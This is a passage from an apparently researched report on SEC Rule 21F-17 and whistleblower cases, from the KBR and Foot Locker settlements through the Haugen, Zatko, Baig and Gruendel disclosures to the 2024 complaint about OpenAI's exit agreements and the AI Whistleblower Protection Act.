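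Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant decrease from many earlier penalties. Monolith had paid more than $10,000 for each of its 22 agreements. Pillsbury found it notable that the SEC brought the Foot Locker case, since there was no apparent fraud or harm to investors and the company had cooperated. The case suggests that the SEC still enforces the rule after the change of chairman, but with smaller penalties.

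### Clauses that nobody enforced

The SEC found violations in both the KBR and the Foot Locker orders, eleven years apart, though it said in each that it knew of no case in which the company had enforced the clause or an employee had kept quiet because of it. Defence lawyers have objected to this from the start. WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* pointed out that KBR had used its form since long before the rule existed. A commentary on JD Supra said KBR appeared to have a robust compliance program and questioned whether it deserved a penalty.

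The objection is fair as far as KBR's intentions go, but it requires evidence that the SEC could rarely find, because an employee who stays silent because of a clause does not tell the agency. The effect was visible in one case. Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers* recounts the SEC's allegation that when its staff contacted some investors in Collector's Coffee, the investors' lawyer replied that a confidentiality agreement prevented them from talking voluntarily.

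Companies have also relied on general exceptions for reports to the government, without much success. Foot Locker's agreement expressly allowed former employees to file a charge with the SEC or take part in its investigations, but the next sentence took away any money they might receive for doing so. Monolith's agreements also contained an exception. At Guggenheim Securities, the code of conduct allowed reports to the government, but the compliance manual banned employees from contacting a regulator without approval and required the stricter policy to apply in a conflict. The SEC charged the firm in 2021.

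SEC staff wrote that an agreement with an exception "may" still violate the rule. A well-drafted exception still helps. KBR's new wording named the SEC among the agencies to which employees could report, and said they could do so without asking permission or telling the company. But it did not mention awards, so an employer could copy it word for word and still break the rule by adding a waiver of awards.

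The SEC infers that an employer impedes reporting when it has employees waive whistleblower awards, because Congress chose money as a way to encourage reports. On a narrow reading, a waiver impedes nobody, since a person who signs one can still talk to the agency. The research on False Claims Act lawsuits gives the SEC's argument some support, though less for an AI researcher who would report her chief executive out of conscience.

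### One court ruling, many settlements

Nearly all the law described so far comes from settlements. A company that settles usually does not admit the SEC's findings, and the findings do not bind anyone else. Starting in 1972, the SEC also required companies that settled without admitting its allegations to promise not to deny them (Kamal, 2026, *SEC Rescinds 54-year-old 'no-deny' Settlement Policy*). It dropped this requirement on May 21, 2026, one day before the Foot Locker order. The silence of earlier companies is therefore poor evidence that they accepted the SEC's reading of the rule. Many probably settled because they expected a penalty of a few hundred thousand dollars to cost less than a lawsuit.

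In *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc* (2021), Judge Victor Marrero ruled that the company and its founder, Mykalai Kontilai, had violated the rule. They had made investors promise not to contact government agencies, sued over the promise after investors communicated with the SEC, and then told other investors about the lawsuit. Marrero rejected arguments that the SEC had exceeded its authority and that the rule infringed free speech. He was also not persuaded by the fact that none of the investors had been an employee.

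Two commentaries in the National Law Review still raise doubts about whether the SEC could write a rule for "any person" under a statute concerned largely with whistleblowers and their employers. This objection matters little to an AI company employee, because the person trying to silence her will usually be her employer. The narrowness of Marrero's ruling should worry her more. He had to decide only on an outright ban on contacting the SEC, followed by a lawsuit, which is a much easier case than an award waiver that nobody enforced. His ruling also does not bind other courts, and it predates the change that gave judges more freedom to reject an agency's reading of a statute.

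The sharpest disagreement within the SEC has been over access to company computers. In April 2022 the agency imposed a $97,000 penalty on David Hansen, a co-founder of the private fraud-detection company NS8. An employee had warned him that NS8 was overstating its number of paying customers. According to Cooley PubCo (2022), the SEC alleged that Hansen then took steps to limit the employee's access to NS8's systems, and that this hindered the employee from communicating with the agency.

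Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented in *Statement in the Matter of David Hansen* (2022). On her reading, Hansen had only opened the employee's work computer through an administrator account and left it, with its password, in the chief executive's office, and the chief executive was the one who restricted the employee's access and later fired him. The employee had already sent the SEC a tip, but the order did not state that Hansen knew about it. Peirce argued that Hansen had at most affected what the employee could tell the SEC, not whether he could talk to it. She also feared that a broad reading of the rule would make it legally risky for companies to protect their data from someone who threatened to disclose it widely. This employee had threatened to tell NS8's customers and investors.

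The dissent's argument applies strongly to AI developers, which have good security reasons to restrict access to model weights and logs. But those logs would also contain much of an employee's evidence of misuse by leadership. If she raises a concern about an executive and loses her access the next day, she can still call the SEC, but with far less evidence. Under the majority's approach, she could argue that the company had broken the rule, though that approach comes from a single settlement that drew a dissent. She would be safer noting what she has seen and filing her tip before she confronts anyone.

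Other critics think the SEC has pushed the rule too hard in general, and the title of Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) raises the same question. In April 2015, Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, said the rule was not a general attack on confidentiality agreements (Zuckerman Law, *SEC Issues Landmark Order Barring Gag Clauses*). In November 2024, Sanjay Wadhwa, then its acting enforcement director, defended larger penalties by saying that the program works only if whistleblowers have "unfettered ability" to share information with the SEC (National Law Review, *SEC Enforcement Director Highlights Increased Penalties for Violations of Whistleblower Rule*). White's reply is convincing, since one clear paragraph is enough to make most agreements comply. Wadhwa's successors seem to agree with him about the rule but not about the penalties.

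### Conversations outside the rule

Suppose the employee in the invented Case A, who has found the chief executive's secret influence campaign, wants to warn a government institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Her exit agreement forbids her to discuss the company's work with outsiders. Rule 21F-17 does not help her, because it covers only communication with the SEC. It also does not cover a conversation with a journalist or another company's safety team, a warning posted online, or a report to the FTC. Other laws may protect some of these disclosures, and a company may choose to allow them. KBR, for example, extended its new wording to reports to any government agency.

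Under the rule, the company cannot stop her from telling the SEC about the campaign if the campaign points to a possible securities violation, such as a false statement to investors about oversight of the models. Without such a connection, she cannot safely rely on the rule.

An employee cannot enforce Rule 21F-17 herself, because only the SEC can bring a case under it. If a former employer threatens her over a report, she must persuade the agency to act or use the separate laws against retaliation, which may let her sue for double back pay. Those laws protect her from what an employer does in response to a report, while a clause that discourages her from reporting falls under Rule 21F-17.

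### What a complaint about wording earns

A violation of Rule 21F-17 is a securities violation, so an employee can seek an award for reporting it. An award requires sanctions of more than $1 million, and most penalties for a silencing clause alone have been far smaller. The table shows what a whistleblower could have received if the penalty had been the only sanction and the SEC had collected it in full.

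| Case | Penalty | Possible award |
|---|---:|---:|
| David Hansen, 2022 | $97,000 | None |
| KBR, 2015 | $130,000 | None |
| Foot Locker, 2026 | $148,000 | None |
| Monolith Resources, 2023 | $225,000 | None |
| BlackRock, 2017 | $340,000 | None |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | $18 million | $1.8 million to $5.4 million |

Of the seven companies that settled in September 2024, only Acadia paid more than $1 million. The SEC does not set these penalties by a fixed formula, but at the 2026 rate of $1,000 an agreement, a company would need more than 1,000 offending agreements before anyone could claim an award. At Monolith's rate, 98 would be enough. An AI developer with a few hundred former employees could therefore face a penalty above or below the $1 million award threshold, depending on which case the SEC followed.

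Tips about the underlying misconduct can be worth far more. Silver Law Group (2026) announced in June that a client had received $19.95 million for reporting an alleged manipulation scheme. The case settled for more than $75 million. An employee with evidence of investor fraud and a silencing agreement has reason to report both, since the SEC may count the two penalties together.

An employee who had only the contract to report would be acting mainly for other people. Whistleblower Network News traces the KBR case to a complaint that the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto filed in February 2014. The complaint led KBR to rewrite its form and try to tell employees across the United States that they could go to the SEC without asking the company's lawyers. The $130,000 penalty was too small for a whistleblower award.

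## 2021 to 2025: technology insiders take product dangers to the SEC

Since 2021, several technology insiders have reported product dangers to the SEC as evidence that investors were misled. Selling a dangerous product does not by itself deceive investors, so an engineer who is worried about a product usually has no securities complaint. These insiders therefore compared internal documents with their company's public statements, argued that the two conflicted, and alleged that investors would have cared about the difference.

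Frances Haugen used this method against Facebook with the most visible results. Insiders at Twitter, WhatsApp and the robot maker Figure AI later made claims similar to hers in some respects, but those claims have produced fewer results so far.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a data scientist and product manager at Facebook (now Meta), secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left in May 2021. Her lawyers sent the SEC at least eight complaints, which CBS News published that October. Hendrix (2021), in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*, lists political division, teenagers' mental health and human trafficking among their subjects. The complaint about harm to children was only five pages long, according to Just Security. Popovich (2022), in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC*, reports that two more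 complaints, on misinformation, followed in February 2022.

Her lawyer, John Tye, explained in KSL's *Whistleblower says Facebook put profit before reining in hate speech* that a listed company must not lie to its investors or withhold material information from them. The complaints therefore compared Facebook's research with its public statements, drawing on testimony to Congress, online posts and media stories as well as SEC filings. AI developers also make many of their safety claims in blog posts and interviews.

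The SEC investigates in confidence and usually comments only when it brings a case, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff rejected Haugen's complaints, are still examining them, or investigated and decided against charges. The same is true of later tips from insiders at Twitter and WhatsApp. Haugen had already left Facebook and had no job there to lose. She testified to the Senate on October 5, 2021, but the results that outsiders can trace most clearly came from private investors and state governments.

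### What survived in the investors' lawsuit

Investors sued Meta in November 2021, after the *Wall Street Journal* published a series based on Haugen's documents. They challenged 60 statements by the company and its executives. In *Ohio Public Employees Retirement System v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let them continue with 14. At that stage, she had to assume that their factual allegations were true. *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, by the investors' law firm BLB&G, describes her as having denied Meta's motion to dismiss "in substantial part", though fewer than a quarter of the statements survived.

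The judge did not count some of Meta's statements, such as its claim to be taking "significant steps" against misinformation, because they were too vague for an investor to rely on.

Other claims failed on the evidence. Meta had said that it proactively detected about 97% of the hate speech it removed. The investors cited an internal analysis that appeared to contradict this, in which users had reported 98% of hate speech and Meta had caught only 2% itself. The judge dismissed the claim because the investors did not say when Meta had produced the analysis, who wrote it or what data it covered.

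The investors had similar trouble with "cross-check", a program that exempted influential users from Meta's ordinary rules. They could quote passages the *Journal* had chosen from internal documents but did not identify who wrote or received them. Their claims about two statements survived because they could also cite a report by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. The board had found that Meta was not "fully forthcoming" about the program.

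Haugen was better placed than these investors because an insider who gives the SEC original files can show who wrote them and when, and because the strict pleading rules that Congress imposed on private securities suits do not apply to the agency. An AI engineer can learn from the investors' difficulty by recording the date, author and recipients of every document she relies on. Dates matter because the judge also refused to treat internal reports from 2017 to 2019 as proof that statements about Meta's algorithm were false in 2021.

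The investors had the most success with their claims about Instagram. Its head, Adam Mosseri, had said that research on teenage girls' mental health found positive and negative effects, both small. The investors pointed to years of internal research, including a finding that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. The judge accepted that this research contrasted with his statement, and she asked fewer questions about who had written it than she had about cross-check. That may be partly because Meta defended these statements poorly, citing no authority for some of its arguments and putting others in a footnote.

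Investors also had to show that executives knew the truth or were deliberately reckless about it. They alleged that every Meta employee had access to the Instagram research, but the judge would not infer that the company's leaders had read it. She relied instead on public discussion of the research by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and two colleagues. Mosseri had referred only to outside research, so the judge dismissed the claims against him, although his statement stayed in the case against the others. This result is awkward for cases about leadership misuse, because investors have less evidence against a chief executive who never mentions how he uses a model than against one who defends himself publicly.

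Finally, the investors could point to a loss. Meta's shares fell by nearly $13 after disclosures about Instagram on September 14 and 28, 2021, and by $16.78 after Haugen identified herself on October 3 and revealed more. By January 2026 the case had reached discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence, but the investors had not yet proved that Meta committed fraud.

### The states' $17 billion

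By far the largest sum came under other laws, when Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay 47 states up to $17 billion over ten years, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). A federal judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). The states had alleged that Meta violated state consumer-protection laws by designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and hiding the risks, and that it violated a federal privacy law by collecting data on children under 13. Meta denied the allegations.

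Haugen's documents probably helped to start this case. Tye confirmed in 2021 that attorneys general from states including California, Vermont and Tennessee had received some of them. All three states were in the coalition that led the investigation. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces that investigation to newspaper reports beginning with the *Journal*'s. The documents' influence on the outcome is much less clear, since the states had been in court for three years and could gather their own evidence.

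Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of its $17 billion settlement with the states only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and together pay the same amount, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Haugen cannot receive an SEC award for the settlement, because the program counts a state attorney general's case only if it is criminal.

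### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Zatko, a well-known hacker who calls himself Mudge, joined Twitter's senior executive team in November 2020 to run its security. Chief executive Parag Agrawal fired him in January 2022. That July, Zatko sent a disclosure to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department through Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that also represented Haugen. His lawyers wrote that he had found "extreme, egregious deficiencies" in every area of his job. Fortune (2022) reported that the complaint was more than 200 pages long.

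Zatko could point to an earlier FTC settlement, which Haugen's investor theory did not need. In that settlement, Twitter had promised to maintain a comprehensive information security program for ten years, with an independent assessment every other year. ASIS International reports that Zatko accused the company of violating those terms. According to Good Morning America, he also alleged that it had misled users and the FTC about privacy and security for more than a decade. Weak security is often just bad management, but a company that has promised the FTC a proper program can break the law by failing to run one, whatever it tells investors.

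Zatko's allegation most obviously relevant to investors was that Twitter had neither the ability nor the interest to count fake accounts accurately. Elon Musk was then trying to back out of his agreement to buy the company and had made the number of fake accounts part of his argument. The timing drew attention to Zatko's claim, but Twitter also used it against him, calling his account a "false narrative" and criticising his "opportunistic timing" in a statement to CNN (2022).

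Musk's bid also affected Twitter's share price, which rose and fell with the chances of the sale. An investor who blamed a loss on the security problems would have had to separate their effect from that of the bid. Musk completed the purchase that October and took the company private.

Lawmakers received a redacted version of Zatko's disclosure, which a Democratic aide passed to CNN, and Zatko testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2022. An award was still possible because he had gone to the agencies before the press reported his claims. But the Dodd-Frank Act did not protect him from being fired, because Twitter had fired him six months before his disclosure. He would have needed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to protect him for his warnings inside the company.

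### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

On October 18, 2022, less than two months after Zatko's disclosure became public, a Meta policy executive asked whether WhatsApp would face the same consequences as "Mudge at Twitter", according to a court complaint by Attaullah Baig, then WhatsApp's head of security. Baig had just told about ten senior executives that WhatsApp's security was failing, and he later sent them an article about Zatko. The complaint appears in Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025).

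According to the complaint, a security exercise in 2021 showed that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could take it without leaving a trace. Baig also alleges that attackers were taking over roughly 100,000 accounts a day in 2022 and 500,000 a day by late 2024. He extrapolated the second figure from a recovery tool that ran for 5% of users and restored about 25,000 accounts a day. The estimate is too high if those users' accounts were taken over more often than other people's.

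Baig believed that these failures violated a 2020 FTC order that came with a $5 billion penalty against the company. He alleges that a manager told him not to write that WhatsApp was breaking the order, partly because the statement could come out in a lawsuit. Cases of this kind depend heavily on documents, and a company that keeps its engineers from writing down their concerns leaves fewer records to compare with its public statements.

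He wrote to Zuckerberg in January 2024. On November 27 he filed a tip with the SEC, alleging that Meta had not told investors about material cybersecurity risks. A week later he told Zuckerberg about the tip. In January 2025 he complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that first receives Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaints. Meta gave him notice of dismissal on February 10, citing poor performance. OSHA had not reached a final decision by September, so he took the claim to federal court.

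Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's retaliation suit against Meta on March 23, 2026, but without prejudice, so he could file a stronger complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he had not sufficiently alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules, or pleaded facts that matched the elements of securities or wire fraud. According to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*, his warnings also did not concern internal accounting controls.

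Baig described WhatsApp's systems in detail, but his complaint was vague when it summed up the fraud he had reported, referring only to misrepresentations "in public filings and statements". His warnings also relied heavily on the FTC's order, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not protect a report merely because it concerns a breach of such an order. An employee in his position would do better to quote a sentence from the annual report in her first written warning and explain which internal record contradicts it. She may feel foolish citing securities law to an engineering manager, but a court may later read that warning to decide whether the law protected her.

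### Robert Gruendel and Figure AI

Figure AI makes humanoid robots and has never listed its shares. Gruendel, its head of product safety, warned chief executive Brett Adcock and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, according to Newsio (2025). In his lawsuit, he says a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door (VnExpress, *Engineer says he was fired*).

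He had also presented a safety plan to two potential investors. He alleges that the plan helped secure their money, and that Figure "gutted" the plan against his advice in the month its funding round closed. The round valued the company at $39 billion. Cutting the plan this way could look fraudulent, according to an account of his claims in KM Journal.

According to the law firm DDG, Figure told Gruendel on September 2, 2025, days after his most detailed written warnings, that his job was over because of a "change in direction". The company has since said that it fired him for poor performance and that his allegations are false. He sued in federal court in California on November 21, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Press accounts describe a claim over his dismissal, but no tip to the SEC or suit by the investors, who may not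 want to damage a company they have just bought into.

Gruendel's allegation connects a safety document to an investment more directly than anything in Haugen's files. If Figure showed its safety plan to two investors, no one has to argue that an investor might have read a blog post. But the sequence of events leaves Figure a defence. If the company sincerely meant to follow the plan when the investors saw it, the plan was not a lie, and companies may change their plans. The fraud claim would be much stronger with an email showing that executives already intended to drop the plan when they presented it, or that they cut it before the money arrived and didn't tell the investors.

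### What made an investor claim credible

The table compares the materials that each insider's allegations offered for an investor claim.

| Insider | Statement at issue | Inside evidence | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen | Instagram's effects on teenage girls were small | Meta's own research | $16.78 after she came forward |
| Zatko | Assurances to users and the FTC about security | What he saw as head of security | Hard to separate from Musk's bid |
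| Baig | "Public filings and statements" | Security exercise, written warnings | Not at issue in a retaliation suit |
| Gruendel | Safety plan shown to two potential investors | The plan and his written warnings | No public share price |

A specific statement by executives seems to have mattered most. Baig had a senior position, years of written warnings and alarming facts, but he could not connect those facts to a fraud. The Instagram claims survived largely because executives had described the research in terms that could be checked against it. The comparison is imperfect, since Baig was suing over his job and the investors over their losses, but both judges asked how the internal facts related to securities law.

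Evidence also has to come from someone who was in a position to know. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a consumer suit over WhatsApp's promises of encryption because it relied on unnamed whistleblowers without showing how they knew what they claimed (National Law Review, *Anonymous and Unsubstantiated*, 2026). An employee of an AI company who reports to the SEC should explain how her job allowed her to see what she describes.

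A fall in the share price matters less to a whistleblower than the Facebook case might suggest, because the SEC, unlike private investors, can bring a case without proving that the deception cost anyone money. A sharp fall is still useful evidence that investors cared, but employees won't have it if they report before the public knows or if their company is privately held.

### Whether the harm itself counted

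In the investors' suit against Meta, harm to teenagers mattered because it contradicted what executives had said. Meta would have had a good defense to that part of the case if it had plainly told investors that Instagram made many girls feel worse about their bodies, even though that disclosure would not have helped the girls.

Other laws dealt with the conduct more directly. The federal children's privacy law restricts the collection of young children's data, even when the company is honest about it. The FTC's orders against Twitter and Meta required them to protect users' information. The states' settlement sets a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18, blocks overnight use, and provides for an independent auditor who may speak to the attorneys general. Meta's investors are suing for money, which would do little for Instagram's users. Some insiders have gone to the FTC about a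 product's effect on the public, as the Microsoft engineer Shane Jones did over an AI image generator.

None of the four insiders based a case on executives using a product for their own ends. Baig's came closest, because he said that any of the 1,500 engineers could have located an elected official from the official's internet address. A leader could abuse that kind of access, and outsiders would have had little chance of noticing. But Baig's tip to the SEC concerned what Meta had failed to tell its investors.

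## 2024 to 2026: the OpenAI employees' complaint and its aftermath

The OpenAI insiders who went to the SEC in June 2024 alleged that the company's contracts discouraged staff from talking to regulators. As far as the public record shows, they did not accuse anyone of misusing a model. Their complaint was narrower than those of Haugen, Zatko and Baig, who each accused a company of misleading people about its product.

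### The exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years. When he resigned in April 2024, he refused to sign the company's exit agreement. On May 11 he wrote on the web forum LessWrong that refusing had cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. The equity had vested, meaning he had already earned it, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million.

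Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the agreements on May 17. People who signed promised never to criticize OpenAI, do anything that might harm its finances or reputation, or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke these promises, risked losing vested equity. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017, and the secrecy clause helps explain why outsiders didn't hear of them for seven years.

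Within days, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity, apologized, and said he had not known the agreements allowed it. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the provisions. In a memo, OpenAI promised to drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from that ban, except where the company had also promised not to criticize them.

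AIWI counts five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them from their agreements, and cites an estimate on LessWrong that more than 500 may have signed. Most people have no reason to announce a release, so OpenAI may have released others too.

Kokotajlo wanted to stay free to criticize OpenAI in public. Rule 21F-17 would not have protected that criticism, because it covers only communication with the SEC. On June 4 he and 12 others published their open letter, which asked AI companies to set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, stop enforcing bans on criticism, and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. Companies could decline these requests, but the complaint to the SEC alleged that part of the same grievance was a violation, which the agency could punish.

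### The letter to Gensler

The complaint reached the SEC in June, according to The Washington Post (2024). On July 1 the complainants' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, sent a seven-page letter urging Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, to investigate. Kohn knew the rule well because his firm had filed the complaint that led to the KBR case. He wrote on behalf of "one or more" whistleblowers, so the number of complainants is unknown. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) quotes the same phrase.

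ABC News reports that whistleblowers gave a copy to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley. The *Post* obtained it from that office and published its story on July 13. Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, responded the same day by releasing a redacted copy of the letter and a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). It kept the complaint itself and its clients' names confidential. Outsiders can therefore read a lawyer's description of the contracts but not the exhibits he gave the SEC.

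### Four contract terms

Kohn objected to four terms in OpenAI's employment and severance agreements and cited earlier SEC orders as precedents against each. The precedents fit some terms better than others.

Kohn's strongest allegation was that employees needed OpenAI's permission before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The SEC had penalized KBR over a similar requirement in 2015, and Kohn also cited the agency's orders against BlueLinx, Guggenheim Securities and Brink's. KBR's form applied to witnesses in internal investigations, but a consent requirement in an ordinary employment contract would reach many more people.

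**Award waivers.** Kohn also alleged that OpenAI made employees give up the payments that Congress created to encourage reporting. He listed five companies that the SEC had charged over such waivers: BlueLinx, Health Net, BlackRock, HomeStreet and Gaia. He left out Monolith Resources, which would have been a useful addition because it was a private company like OpenAI and the SEC had penalized it only ten months earlier.

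According to Kohn, OpenAI's ban on criticism contained no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC. His logic is good, since a tip about fraud is plainly disparaging, and a former employee with $2 million at stake might well read the clause literally. The precedent he cited, the Brink's order, is less direct because the SEC's objection there was that employees had to get approval before disclosing information. To apply the order to OpenAI, the SEC would have to reason that a flat ban on negative statements deters tips at least as much as an approval requirement does.

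Kohn objected that employees had to keep the agreements confidential even though the agreements violated securities law. He relied on the order against J.P. Morgan Securities, whose clients had promised not to reveal that their settlement agreements existed. The comparison is fair, because an employee who cannot show anyone her contract will find it hard to complain about it.

Two further accusations went beyond the SEC's own rule. Kohn told The Washington Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade-secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. Luskin (2024), in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, notes that his firm also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to the government in order to report a suspected violation. (Luskin worked for the firm.)

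Kohn also raised a criminal law against retaliation, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. This law seems hard to apply to the employees' contracts. It covers deliberately harming someone for having given a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense, and most employees sign their contracts before they have reported anything.

All the SEC orders were settlements, not court rulings. But if Kohn described the wording accurately, the SEC could have brought a case against OpenAI in July 2024 without extending its past practice very far.

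### What Kohn wanted the SEC to do

Kohn asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contained a nondisclosure clause. He wanted the company to tell all current and former employees about its violations and their right to report to the SEC anonymously. He also wanted a fine for "each improper agreement" and an order to undo the effect of the old ones.

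OpenAI had already begun to change its contracts, but Kohn argued that this should not spare it a penalty. Legal Dive points out that new wording does not help people who signed the old version and still think it binds them. The KBR settlement had dealt with former signatories. The later Foot Locker case also supports Kohn's argument, since that company was penalized even though it had started changing its wording early.

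A fine for each agreement could have determined whether his clients received anything. If 500 people had signed offending agreements (a guess, though close to the LessWrong estimate), OpenAI would have paid about $5.1 million at Monolith's rate of just over $10,000 an agreement, and the whistleblowers could have shared roughly $510,000 to $1.5 million. At Foot Locker's rate of $1,000, the penalty would have been $500,000, too small for an award.

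### Why a worry about AI safety went to the SEC

In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, Kohn (2024) publicly asked for an investigation of the agreements and of "the underlying issues or misconduct that employees may have been intimidated from disclosing". He did not say that there was any such misconduct, or what it was. The violations he listed in the letter all concern contracts. The complaint may contain more, but it is confidential, so nobody can cite it as evidence that OpenAI's leaders misused a model.

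The violations Kohn listed did not include rushed safety testing, though readers at the time could easily have thought the complaint covered it. On July 12, the day before it reported on the letter, the *Post* reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. That account came from employees who spoke to the newspaper, and OpenAI denied cutting corners. Grassley later cited both stories in a single letter to Altman.

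The limits of other agencies help explain why his clients went to the SEC. No federal regulator supervised AI safety in 2024, and, as Sayidali and colleagues observe, the risks that worried the signatories of the open letter were not yet illegal. But the SEC could punish a company for a contract that silenced people without judging whether advanced AI was dangerous.

The SEC's program also offered anonymity. According to Luskin, Kohn thinks the safest way to raise an AI safety concern is to file anonymously with the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which runs a similar program. Whistleblowers' lawyers have a financial interest in giving this advice, but it is still sensible for an employee who fears exposure and has a securities violation to report.

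Kohn tried to connect AI safety with the SEC's work by citing President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. He told Gensler that the order made every federal agency responsible for mitigating the risks of AI. This was the weakest part of the letter, because the SEC gets its powers from the securities statutes, and an executive order cannot turn a safety risk into investor fraud. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rest of Kohn's argument did not depend on the order, because Rule 21F-17 already applied to the contracts.

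### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the *Post* that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Removing those terms addressed one of Kohn's four objections. The policy was a weaker defense, since a similar one had not protected Guggenheim.

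According to AIWI, five senators wrote to Altman in July asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any provisions that could penalize employees for raising concerns. Warren and Trahan, two Massachusetts Democrats in Congress, sent a separate letter criticizing the lifelong ban on disparagement.

Grassley (2024) wrote on August 1, after his staff had twice spoken to OpenAI's and asked for records. He gave Altman until August 15 to answer three questions:

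- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and could he see the new versions?
- How many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI allowed it?
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and how had they ended?

The question about permission was well chosen, because even one recorded request would suggest that employees took the consent clause seriously. A count of zero would have proved little, since employees might have had nothing to report or might have been afraid to ask. The question about investigations covered more than the contracts, since the press had already reported an SEC inquiry into whether OpenAI's investors were misled.

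In October 2024 OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which it said had long been in place. The policy stated that OpenAI did not prohibit anyone from reporting to the SEC or other agencies that enforce the law. It did not mention Congress or make clear whether an employee had to tell the company first.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, settles both points. Employees may report to the SEC, Congress or California's attorney general, among others, and "do not need to notify OpenAI in advance", which is the opposite of the consent requirement Kohn described. But neither version's main text mentions whistleblower awards, so an employee would have to check their own contract for a waiver.

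The 2026 policy would cover some misconduct by leaders that securities law might not. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include self-dealing, bypassing access controls, and using the company's resources or information for personal purposes. In the hypothetical Case C, an employee would not have to identify a deceived investor to report that the leaders had diverted computing capacity to their own venture.

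Her difficulty would be who received the report. OpenAI's compliance team runs the anonymous hotline, and investigators take their findings to "the appropriate manager". The company says that it checks for conflicts of interest when assigning a case, and that it may notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations. AIWI still found it unclear how independent the process is from executives, and warned that the promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding. Both weaknesses matter a great deal if the suspect is the chief executive.

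The policy is nonetheless good by industry standards. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies, though AIWI had given OpenAI feedback on the earlier version and so had a stake in the result. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure.

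Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. A co-founder said in July 2024 that the company had been removing these terms since June 1 and would not enforce existing ones. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that such agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0.

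Companies can change their voluntary policies, and The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

### No public result from the SEC

By December 2026 the SEC had not announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. Kohn said in July 2024 that the agency had responded to the complaint, but neither he nor the SEC confirmed an investigation. The staff may have closed the matter, may have decided OpenAI's changes were enough, or may still be working on it.

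Thirty months is a long wait for a case about contract wording. The SEC settled with KBR about 14 months after the complaint against that company. But it settled with Foot Locker almost two years after the company stopped using its waivers, so a late case against OpenAI remains possible.

The complaint also did not prompt OpenAI's best-known concession. In May 2024, after Kokotajlo's refusal and Piper's reporting but before anyone filed with the SEC, the company promised to drop the non-disparagement clause. The complaint and the letters from Congress may have encouraged the policies OpenAI published later, as may California's SB 53, which OpenAI cites in the 2026 version.

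### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The clearest consequence in Washington is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on May 15, 2025. His office presents the bill as a response to restrictive agreements at AI companies and cites his letter to Altman as background. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it.

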